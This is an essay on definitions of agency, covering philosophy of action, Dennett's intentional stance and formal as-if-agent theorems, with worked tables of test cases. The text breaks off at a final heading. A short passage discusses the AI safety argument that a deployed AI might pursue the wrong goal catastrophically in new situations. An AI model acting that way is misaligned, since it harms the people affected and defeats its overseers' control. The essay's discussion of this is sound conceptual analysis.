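# Formal definitions of agency and where they part from ordinary judgement

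## What an agent is in everyday thought, philosophy and mathematics

Broadly, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Almost everyone agrees that human beings are agents. Economists, biologists and computer scientists also use the word, but they disagree about what else it covers.

Michael Wooldridge's first example of an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter on software that acts on its own, is a thermostat. It has a sensor for the room's temperature, two possible actions (heating on, heating off) and a rule for choosing between them. Wooldridge grants that people are not used to thinking of thermostats as agents. In the section *What is Artificial Intelligence?* of their 2023 textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth list worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, humans, companies and countries as agents, along with the wind and rain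 that erode a landscape. The first edition of the book, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, included gravity and a lamp, which few people outside the field would call an agent. Wooldridge reports that the field has no accepted definition of an agent, only a consensus that autonomy is central, and he finds autonomy hard to define too.

### Doings and happenings

Everyday thought starts from a contrast between what someone does and what merely happens. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), Luca Ferrero gives the example of a person knocked to the ground by a gust of wind, who does not do anything in falling but does something when she gets up again. A dog chasing a ball is also doing something, while the motion of the galaxies merely happens. This contrast affects how people behave. They don't dodge a dog the way they would dodge a flying ball,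 and they might ask the dog's owner for a justification but wouldn't ask the dog. Sneezes and compulsions are harder to classify.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes two distinctions. A fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. A long tradition also distinguishes what such animals do from what human beings do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater.

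Both lines are easier to see than to define. "An agent is something that can do things" only repeats the word. "An agent is something that makes things happen" also covers the sun, which causes sunburn, and the vinegar that curdles milk; both examples are Ferrero's. He thinks purpose is the better clue. A creature pursuing a goal adjusts when something blocks it and stops once it reaches the goal. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom however often you push it, and Ferrero notes that we might want to exclude physical systems of this kind, which simply tend toward an equilibrium. He leaves open whether observable behaviour alone can separate the dog from the marble, or whether we have to look for a representation of the goal inside the dog. The formal definitions divide over this question.

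### Acting for a reason

Twentieth-century philosophers of action worked mostly on the upper line. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down. If we ask why, the answer is that he is working a pump. If we keep asking, we learn that he is pumping to fill the house's water supply, and that he is filling it to poison the people who live there. Each answer redescribes the same movement in terms of a further end. If he replies "I did not know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and his action was not intentional under that description. "For no particular reason" still counts as an answer. Anscombe contrasts "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill", which describes a far more complex kind of doing because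 it draws on the whole concept of human action.

Donald Davidson added in 1963 that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. Suppose Larry goes to the barber. He wants a haircut and believes the barber will give him one. He also wants a cream soda and believes the barber sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, yet he went for the haircut. Davidson's explanation was that only the haircut pair caused him to go. He called such a pair, a desire for an end and a belief about how to reach it, the primary reason for the action.

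Davidson's opponents, many of them followers of Wittgenstein, held that reasons make an action intelligible without causing it. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but that the desire to signal a turn is part of what makes an arm movement an intentional signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson replied that logical links hold between descriptions of events, and that the events are still separate. For example, the sun causes sunburn, even though a burn only counts as sunburn if the sun caused it.

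This work led to what philosophers call the standard theory of action. It holds that something is an intentional action, done for reasons, if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the matching theory of agency is that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

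The phrase "in the right way" is needed to rule out cases like one Davidson imagined, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and it matched them, but he did not let go intentionally. One popular proposal requires the mental state to keep guiding the movement, so that the climber would have moved his hands differently had the rope been stickier. The nervous climber does not meet this requirement. No proposal has won general agreement, but asking what a system would have done in different circumstances is useful well outside this debate.

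The theory has a second problem, which matters more for defining agents in general. It requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which most of its defenders take to be real internal states with content. (The main alternative is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which ties them to successful prediction.) Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such states. On that view a dog has no beliefs to act on, so if the standard theory covers all agency, a dog is not an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a milder reading, on which the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds that need no mental representation. This reading allows a dog to be an agent but doesn't define the simpler kinds. In the broadest sense of the word, any two things in causal contact act on each other, so almost everything is an agent. People ordinarily count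 dogs as agents but not stones, which puts the everyday concept somewhere between these extremes.

### Inputs, outputs and expected utility

In computer science, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The agent's perceptions are its input and its actions are its output.

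The mathematics needs only a few terms. A history *h* is the record of the exchange up to the latest input. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each output after each history. The environment is whatever receives the outputs and produces the inputs. Together, policy and environment fix a probability *P*(τ | π) for every complete course of events τ. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each course of events and so represents a goal. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

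EU(π) = Σ *P*(τ | π) · *u*(τ), summed over all τ.

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility in the given environment.

Russell and Norvig's example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its policy is to suck up any dirt and otherwise move to the other square. They award a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and no policy has a higher expected score.

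A three-step version is small enough to work out by hand. The robot starts on A, each square is dirty with probability one half, independently of the other, and the score counts the clean squares after each action. The table compares this robot with one that sucks up dirt where it stands but never moves. The last column gives the first robot's score if it loses a point for every move.

| Dirt at the start | Suck or move | Suck or stay | Suck or move, with a cost for moving |
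|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A only | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B only | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility | 5.25 | 4.5 | 3.25 |

"Suck or move" is optimal on the first measure because no policy could clean faster in any of the four cases. Once moving is penalised, it scores lower than the robot that stays put, which still scores 4.5. The robot is the same under both measures. Whoever set up the problem chose the utility function and decided to treat the robot as the agent and the floor as its environment.

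Russell and Norvig point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the input "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. For them, the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Poole and Mackworth treat purpose similarly in *Agents Situated in Environments*, from their second edition. They call agents with preferences purposive and group the rest as "nature". Whether a dog counts as purposive or as part of nature depends on what the modeller needs.

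One might hope that a theorem could supply the utility function. The best-known candidate is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose the preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: any two lotteries are comparable;
- transitivity: there are no cycles of preference;
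- continuity: small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged.

If preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This is a strong result, but it assumes the preferences, so someone must decide that a system has preferences before applying it.

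The division into agent and environment raises the same difficulty. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) observes that the laws of physics are the same in a region of space that contains a human and in one that does not, and asks what makes the first region different. He argues that the usual loop of perception and action is too restrictive to explain the difference because it identifies agents with fixed sets of variables. His thesis proposes formal definitions of entities, their actions and their perceptions for simple artificial universes. It does not define the pursuit of goals, although he considers this a defining feature of agents.

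### Eight test cases

Any proposed definition has to return some verdict on particular systems. These eight serve as a common set.

- A falling stone drops until something stops it, and then lies still.
- A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs, changes direction at random, and changes direction less often while food is getting more concentrated, so that it drifts toward the food.
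- An insect, the female sphex wasp, drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to check it; if someone moves the caterpillar a few inches meanwhile, she drags it back and checks again, and Russell and Norvig report that she does so even after dozens of interruptions.
- A game-playing program such as AlphaZero picks moves in chess or Go, having learned by playing against itself.
- A corporation designs and sells products that take more skills than any one employee has.
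- A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and developers build on it both chatbots and systems that browse the web and write code.
- A human goes to the barber because he wants a haircut.

A false positive is a system that meets a definition of agency but is not an agent by ordinary judgement. A false negative is the reverse. Both labels assume that ordinary judgement is settled, which is safe for a human or a stone but much less safe for a corporation or a language model. Finding out what people actually say about such unclear cases partly requires experiments.

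### What a definition is for

How much a false positive matters depends on the definition's purpose. One purpose is to match ordinary usage by finding the rule people already follow, perhaps without being able to state it, when they call a dog an agent but not a stone. Every clear mismatch is then evidence against the definition, and classifying even one falling stone as an agent counts heavily against it.

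The other aim is to replace a vague notion with a more exact and useful one. Rudolf Carnap called this explication, and one of his examples was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales although people once called whales fish. Nobody thinks the zoologists made a mistake, so a replacement can differ from ordinary usage in some cases and still succeed. It can fail by losing so many central cases that it changes the subject, by being less exact than it looks, so that two careful people apply it to the same system and disagree, or by classifying things in ways that teach us nothing, as when it counts a calculator as an agent. By this standard, the textbooks that list thermostats as agents are not mistaken, since their definitions are meant for analysing systems rather than reporting what people mean. Calling a lamp an agent is harder to defend, because it is not obvious what anyone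 learns from it.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that definitions of agency vary with the purposes behind them. Instead of drawing a single line between agents and non-agents, they propose seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself, scores low but not negligibly, and so does a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room. A grain of sand in a current may follow a path similar to the larva's, but it has none of the capacities that explain the larva's path. This approach fits the intuition that agency comes in degrees. However, it doesn't settle what it is for a system to have a goal, which anyone scoring goal-directedness needs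 to know already.

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, have a practical reason to want that settled. Levine argues that an AI agent is safe only if both its goals and its beliefs are sound. A delivery drone could carry explosives instead of pizzas, and even a drone with a harmless goal is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. With exact definitions of "goal" and "belief", researchers could measure whether a system has goals and beliefs, and what they are. Levine arranges a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a scale of increasing agency and asks what increases. The measures available now do not depend on an answer. One of them, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. On a suite of software tasks it had reached about sixteen hours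 by May 2026, having doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and faster recently. A system's time horizon does not show whether it has a goal or what that goal is.

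## Dennett's intentional stance

The standard theory of action explains what someone does by internal states that cause the right movements. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asked when describing a thing as having beliefs and desires helps us predict its behaviour, and he based his account of what it is to have them on the answer. On this account, we can find out whether a dog believes anything without examining its internal workings.

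Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, named his method the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. "Intentional" here refers to intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them *about* something, and does not mean "on purpose".

### Three ways to predict

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook uses a modest version of it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Quantum effects aside, the physical stance should always work in principle, but the calculation is infeasible for anything complicated.

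When you take the design stance, you ignore what a thing is made of and assume it will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The same approach works for hearts and kidneys, which natural selection designed. It fails when a thing breaks, so to predict what an alarm clock filled with liquid helium will do, you have to go back to physics.

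To take the intentional stance toward something is to treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but riskier. Dennett (1991) writes in *Real Patterns* that physical predictions override design predictions, which override intentional ones, but that the more reliable methods usually take more calculation than anyone can manage.

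### How an intentional prediction works

The fullest description of the method comes from Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

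Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. You could work out the ratio of spectacles to trousers in the room you are in, but you probably have no interest in it, so you shouldn't be credited with a belief about it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone might wrongly think a shop is open because a friend, who is usually right, told her so. For desires, Dennett starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes is a means to these. He first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then assumes less rationality if its behaviour requires it.

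Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour is circular. If a man stands under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett breaks the circle by asking what desires an animal ought to have. He bases the answer on what it needs to survive and reproduce, and he trusts natural selection to have made its behaviour broadly suit those needs. We can therefore predict which way a mouse will go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without having studied mice.

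His main example is a chess computer. Suppose you have left a knight where the computer can take it, and you want to know whether it will. From the physical stance you would trace the currents through the machine until it printed a move. From the design stance you would carry out the instructions of its program by hand, and even in 1971 the best programs had become too complex for their own designers to do this. From the intentional stance you ask for the most rational move, given:

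- the goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence);
- the constraints (the rules of chess);
- the information the computer has (where the pieces stand, and perhaps how far ahead you can see).

You notice that the computer would lose a rook a few moves after taking the knight. You attribute to it the belief that this would happen and the desire to keep the rook, so you predict that it won't take the knight. Often no single move stands out, but the method still narrows the options. Dennett reckons that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

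The prediction can fail because the machine breaks down or because the program is too weak to detect the threat to the rook. In the second case, you lower your estimate of the computer's skill and keep using the intentional stance. If you have to keep making such corrections, the intentional stance becomes unwieldy and the design stance works better.

### What it is to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, since anyone who prefers to speak of its "information store" and "goal specifications" will make the same predictions. Ten years later he answered the question by defining a believer as a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". He held that such a system has a particular belief if and only if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief.

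Strictly speaking, this defines believers rather than agents. But the strategy treats its object as a rational agent acting on its desires, so the definition is easily extended to agency. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, does this by defining an agent as anything that is reliably predictable in this way.

The thesis does not require beliefs to exist as separate items in the head. Some philosophers, notably Jerry Fodor, thought they must exist that way, as sentences in a "language of thought" that the brain stores and processes. In 1981 Dennett expected some version of this to prove correct, but he regarded it as a separate empirical claim. Predictions from beliefs and desires could succeed even if nothing in the brain was structured like them. A dog can therefore have beliefs without having any language, a view Davidson would have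 rejected.

The strategy also works, to a small extent, on things that nobody really regards as believers. We can say that a clam keeps its shell shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second best. Dennett refused to look for an extra test to separate real believers from things we only treat as believers, because he thought the search would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling. His only criterion is therefore that the strategy must predict a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". He did not quantify either word, though people who have since formalised the stance have tried to.

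### The lectern

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that the thesis excludes nothing, using the example of the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett replies that the intentional strategy gives us no predictive power over the lectern that we did not already have. We already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But for people, animals and computers, the strategy is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

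This reply rules out both the lectern and a falling stone as believers, even if we say the stone "wants" to reach the ground. We chose that desire after watching stones fall, and physics tells us when the stone will land as well as where. But the reply compares the intentional strategy with the other methods available to the predictor, and those vary between predictors. An engineer who understands a thermostat's circuit can't predict its behaviour any better by ascribing beliefs to it, but a householder might. If predictive gain is the test, it seems the thermostat could be a believer for the householder but not for the engineer.

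### A perfect predictor

Robert Nozick took this point to its extreme by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us to predict our behaviour, just as an engineer does not need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. He asked whether we would then fail to count as believers from their point of view.

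Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real, however good their predictions were. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but fail to see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

Dennett also imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian predict what will happen next. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.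 Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs.

What makes a pattern "real" is still vague at this point, and Dennett offered a criterion ten years later. Take a picture made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Every row runs ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, so that the picture shows five black bars. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Saying "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. Now let some noise into the picture, so that each dot has a probability *p* of flipping to the other colour. An exact description must also list the exceptions, and by a standard result in information theory the best code for them needs on average about

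900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This comes to about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise and about 730 at 25 per cent. It is the full 900 at 50 per cent, so mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

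He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all others go off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error, so anyone can take the Martians' position. In principle, a computer that plays chess could be built out of these cells. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would take about ten trillion cells. An observer using only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to learn the next move, while one who recognises the chess player can predict it by working out White's best move.

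I don't see how the Martians could answer the reply that a shorter description still exists even if someone can do without it.

 

However, the criterion shows only that there is a pattern, not that the pattern is one of beliefs and desires. The lectern's behaviour also has a very short description, "stays put". The criterion can exclude the lectern only if it requires an intentional description to do better than simpler descriptions of the same behaviour, and Dennett gives no exact way to compare them.

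Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, comes closer with what he calls the unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and desires only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to speak of what it wants. Another animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its movements have nothing in common except that each is likely to bring it food in such circumstances. Only someone who sees this can predict that it will go after a particular rabbit in some way or other. The condition excludes the lectern without appealing to anyone's ignorance, which makes it a better reply than Dennett's own.

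### Whether agency depends on the observer

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. A chess computer's opponent might take the intentional stance towards it, its programmer the design stance and its repairman the physical stance. Critics concluded that he had made belief depend on the observer's interests.

Dennett later conceded that he had sometimes invited this reading, and he rejected it. He held that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works once we adopt it is an objective fact. Bennett blames the word "stance" for making Dennett sound less of a realist than he is. The reading persists in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which takes Dennett's story about Martians to show that having beliefs is partly relative to the observer, although Dennett told it to argue for an objective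 pattern. The post does agree with him that the stance's success is objective.

His reply works for whether something is a believer, but less well for what it believes and wants, as one of his own examples shows. Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella differently, and over the years both predict her behaviour well. They make different mistakes, which each dismisses as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett argues that even if Brown is right, Jones may treat this as one more mistake, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Both patterns may be equally real, in which case the observer is free to choose either.

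That is a large concession for anyone who wants to know which goal a system has. Dennett had earlier called such ties negligible in practice for human beings, comparing them to rival solutions of a cipher, which become less likely as the text gets longer. This argument is more reassuring for people, whose behaviour is rich and well known, than for a system with a short or monotonous record. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of it.

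### What a thermostat lacks

Dennett's thesis conflicts most with ordinary judgement in the case of the thermostat. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he leaves them with little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. The most we can say is that it "believes" that some A is too F or too G, and that its beliefs concern this boiler only because someone has attached it to this one.

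Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose its fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes it harder to connect the device to anything other than a room's heating. If we move it to a different environment, it detects the change and adjusts. In the end only one interpretation of its states is practically possible, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

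The device does not suddenly acquire a representation of the world at any point in this process. The simple thermostat has a very undemanding one, and human beings have an extremely demanding one. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree but replies that some things can still be too simple to have beliefs. A single rule connecting temperature to a switch covers everything an ordinary thermostat does, so on his condition it has none. This agrees better with what people ordinarily say, and Dennett would give up little by accepting it, since the improved thermostat still counts as having beliefs.

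### The eight test cases

Dennett discusses thermostats, chess computers and human beings himself. The other verdicts in the table come from applying his thesis.

| System | What the strategy predicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Nothing that physics does not predict better | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Heating goes off once the room is warm | Agent in a minimal sense |
| Bacterium | Drift toward food | Agent in a minimal sense |
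| Sphex wasp | A stocked burrow, unless someone interferes | Weak case |
| AlphaZero | Strong moves and usually a win | Agent, but only within its games |
| Corporation | Responses to prices, rivals and laws | Agent |
| Language model | Varies with the prompt and the task | Depends on the evidence |
| Human | Most everyday behaviour | Clear case |

Bennett's condition would probably exclude the bacterium as well as the thermostat, because one rule about when to change direction explains the bacterium's swimming. The wasp is harder to classify, because treating her as wanting to feed her young predicts much of her behaviour, but not that she will recheck the burrow dozens of times. Dennett says that the less adaptable the behaviour is, the more we hedge our talk of beliefs. His example is a duckling that "believes" the first moving thing it sees is its mother.

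Using this strategy, a weaker player can predict that AlphaZero will win but not which move it will make next, because the player cannot work out its best move.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that a future language model really is an agent under a given prompt if it behaves like one and we cannot explain its behaviour through its design or mechanism. This makes the model's agency depend on our ignorance, which Dennett's answer to the Martians was meant to avoid. It would be truer to his thesis to ask whether we can predict the model's behaviour across many varied tasks by ascribing goals to it, however well we understand its workings.

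### The dispute over new situations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on jbkjr's post that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency, but objected that it cannot support the usual argument that AI is dangerous. According to that argument, a deployed AI system may do something new and catastrophic because it is pursuing the wrong goal. But if "it is pursuing a goal" only means that the intentional strategy predicts the system's behaviour, then we have checked this only in situations we have observed, none of which involved human extinction. It is unclear why the strategy should keep working in a situation that does.

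jbkjr answered that we can demand more than a fit to past behaviour. We can require the model of the system's beliefs and desires to keep predicting correctly in circumstances unlike those it was built on. To find such a model we need further assumptions, for example about how the system is put together and which ways of generalising its training favours. These assumptions explain *why* the predictions carry over. They do not replace the intentional stance as an account of what "agent" means. Shah replied that he agreed with all of this.

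So the definition still holds, but we cannot tell from a good record of predictions alone what a system will do next. Dennett conceded something similar in 1971, when he wrote that intentional theory "presupposes and does not explain rationality or intelligence". He described every use of it as a loan that theorists must repay by finding the mechanism.

The intentional stance makes predictions about new situations. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and then moves the bar an inch further away. A law about bodily movements implies that the mouse will jab at the empty air, while the intentional stance implies that it will take a fifth step. We trust the second prediction because natural selection has shaped mice to get food in changing surroundings. We lack that reason for trust with an AI system. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*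 notes that we also cannot start by assuming that an AI wants survival, food or comfort, so it is harder to know which desires it "ought" to have.

Two chess programs could have made the same moves in every game so far, even though one searches for a good move in each position and the other looks up stored replies, as Ned Block's imagined lookup-table machine does for conversation. Their records would support the intentional strategy equally well, but only the program that searches would give us a reason to expect a sensible move in a position that nobody foresaw. We would have to look inside to know which program we were facing.

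Chris Leong, another commenter on the post, thought that the everyday concept of an agent includes something about its internal workings. A metal ball steered by a magnet might look like an agent from the intentional stance, but few people would call it one once they knew about the magnet. Leong suggested that we also expect an agent to have goals, to be able to model what would happen if it acted differently, and to use those models to pursue its goals. He admitted that each of these conditions is vague and needs its own definition.

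## Why any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal

Whatever a system does, we can write down a goal that its behaviour serves perfectly. Dennett's example is a lectern, which can be explained as staying put because it wants to. So if an agent is anything that acts optimally for some goal, everything is an agent.

### Two goals that always fit

If a utility function assigns zero to every course of events, every policy has an expected utility of zero, so every policy is optimal. For example, a broken thermostat maximises this function just as well as a working one.

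Since this goal fits every behaviour, it explains none. We might therefore ask for a goal that fits one behaviour and no other. For a deterministic policy, which always gives the same output after the same history, this is almost as easy. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses the following construction. For a policy π, a history *h* and an action *a*, let

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π takes action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

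A system that follows π earns a point at every step, but it could sometimes earn more by departing from π. Suppose a chess program earns a point for every move that π would make. If a move that π would not make prolongs the game, the program could give up one point now to earn several later. To prevent this, the first departure from π must forfeit all later points. Then no other policy does as well, except one that differs from π only in situations that never arise.

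The goal "do exactly what is done" is trivial, and it fits the behaviour only because we defined it to match. For a falling stone, we don't even have to construct a goal. If we model the stone as having only one possible output at each moment, it has only one possible policy, which is therefore optimal for any goal.

### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

Both examples hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also vary the environment in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, because Dennett's strategy ascribes beliefs as well as desires. They study as-if agents, systems that behave as a rational agent would, and leave open whether a real agent must meet further conditions. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows how the robot would respond to any sequence of inputs.

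They describe the robot's behaviour by a *transducer*, which has two parts:

- a probability for each output the system might give now;
- a rule that takes this output and the next input, and returns a new transducer describing the system's behaviour from then on.

A thermostat that starts with its heater off first outputs "off" with probability 1. If the next reading is "cold", it then behaves like a thermostat that starts with its heater on. If the reading is "warm", it behaves as it did at the start. A transducer contains the same information as a policy and nothing about the system's inner workings.

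The theorist then makes up a *teleo-environment*, a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and produces the system's sensor readings. It also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. The theorist ascribes to the system the goal of making success happen at least once, and further successes make no difference.

Let *S*(π, ε) be the probability that success ever occurs when policy π interacts with teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if

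*S*(π, ε) ≥ *S*(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

In that case ε is a *permissible attribution*. The theorist can say without contradiction that the system believes its surroundings work as ε describes and wants the success that ε defines. Whether an attribution is permissible doesn't depend on the system's real surroundings, so a thermostat in an office may have one that describes a submarine. Most systems have many permissible attributions. McGregor and colleagues see this as an advantage of their approach, because they think an observer can choose to take the intentional stance in more than one way.

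### A goal for every deterministic system

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because all policies are equally good in an environment where success never occurs. A stricter condition requires the system's policy to be *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment, so that anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic.

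A random policy fails because a policy without the randomness can do at least as well. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on a heater. Its policy is an equal mixture of one that turns the heater on at that point and one that doesn't, so its probability of success is the average of theirs. An average can't be higher than both of its numbers, so at least one of the two policies does at least as well as the coin-tosser.

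For deterministic policies, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, construct an environment that tests the system at every step. Here it is for the thermostat, which has two actions, "on" and "off":

1. At each step the environment produces a reading, cold or warm with equal probability, and independently produces success with probability 3/4.
2. If the system's action at that step is the one the thermostat would take, the test goes on.
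3. If the system takes the other action, success never occurs at any later step.

The thermostat gets a new 3/4 chance of succeeding at every step forever, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that first goes wrong at step *n* gets only *n* chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)ⁿ.

| System | When it first goes wrong | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Never | 1 |
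| Heater that never comes on | Just after the first cold reading | 27/28 |
| Reversed thermostat: starts off, then heats only when warm | Step 2 | 15/16 |
| Coin toss at every step | Any step, with probability 1/2 | 6/7 |

For the heater that never comes on, the first cold reading is the *n*th with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and the mistake follows at step *n* + 1. The probability that this heater fails is therefore the sum of (1/2)ⁿ · (1/4)ⁿ⁺¹ over all *n*, which is 1/28.

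Any policy that differs from the thermostat's must differ after some sequence of readings. Every sequence can occur, and there is always some chance that success has not happened yet, so a policy that differs always does worse. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, the system's later actions would make no difference, and no policy would be uniquely optimal.

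Nobody would describe a thermostat as believing that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that attributing such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real system, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one permissible attribution above another. They think a way to rank them may come from the limits on what a system can compute. For now, they treat the theorem as a kind of "no-go" result for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour, since being optimal for some goal does not distinguish one behaviour from any other.

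All eight test cases have a permissible attribution. Requiring a unique optimum excludes those that behave randomly, but randomness is unrelated to agency. The stone and the thermostat pass, and so does the sphex wasp if it always does the same thing in the same circumstances. The bacterium fails because it changes direction at random. A language model passes if it always picks the likeliest next fragment of text and fails if it draws fragments at random according to their probabilities. AlphaZero passes only if it never chooses a move by chance. Humans and corporations pass only if their behaviour contains no real randomness. The stone is therefore a false positive, and the human is a false negative if there is any chance in how a brain works.

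A record of past behaviour rules out even fewer goals than a full policy does. The research organisation AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks the observed history above every other. For example, even a series of coin tosses fits the goal of producing exactly that series.

### How the attributed beliefs change

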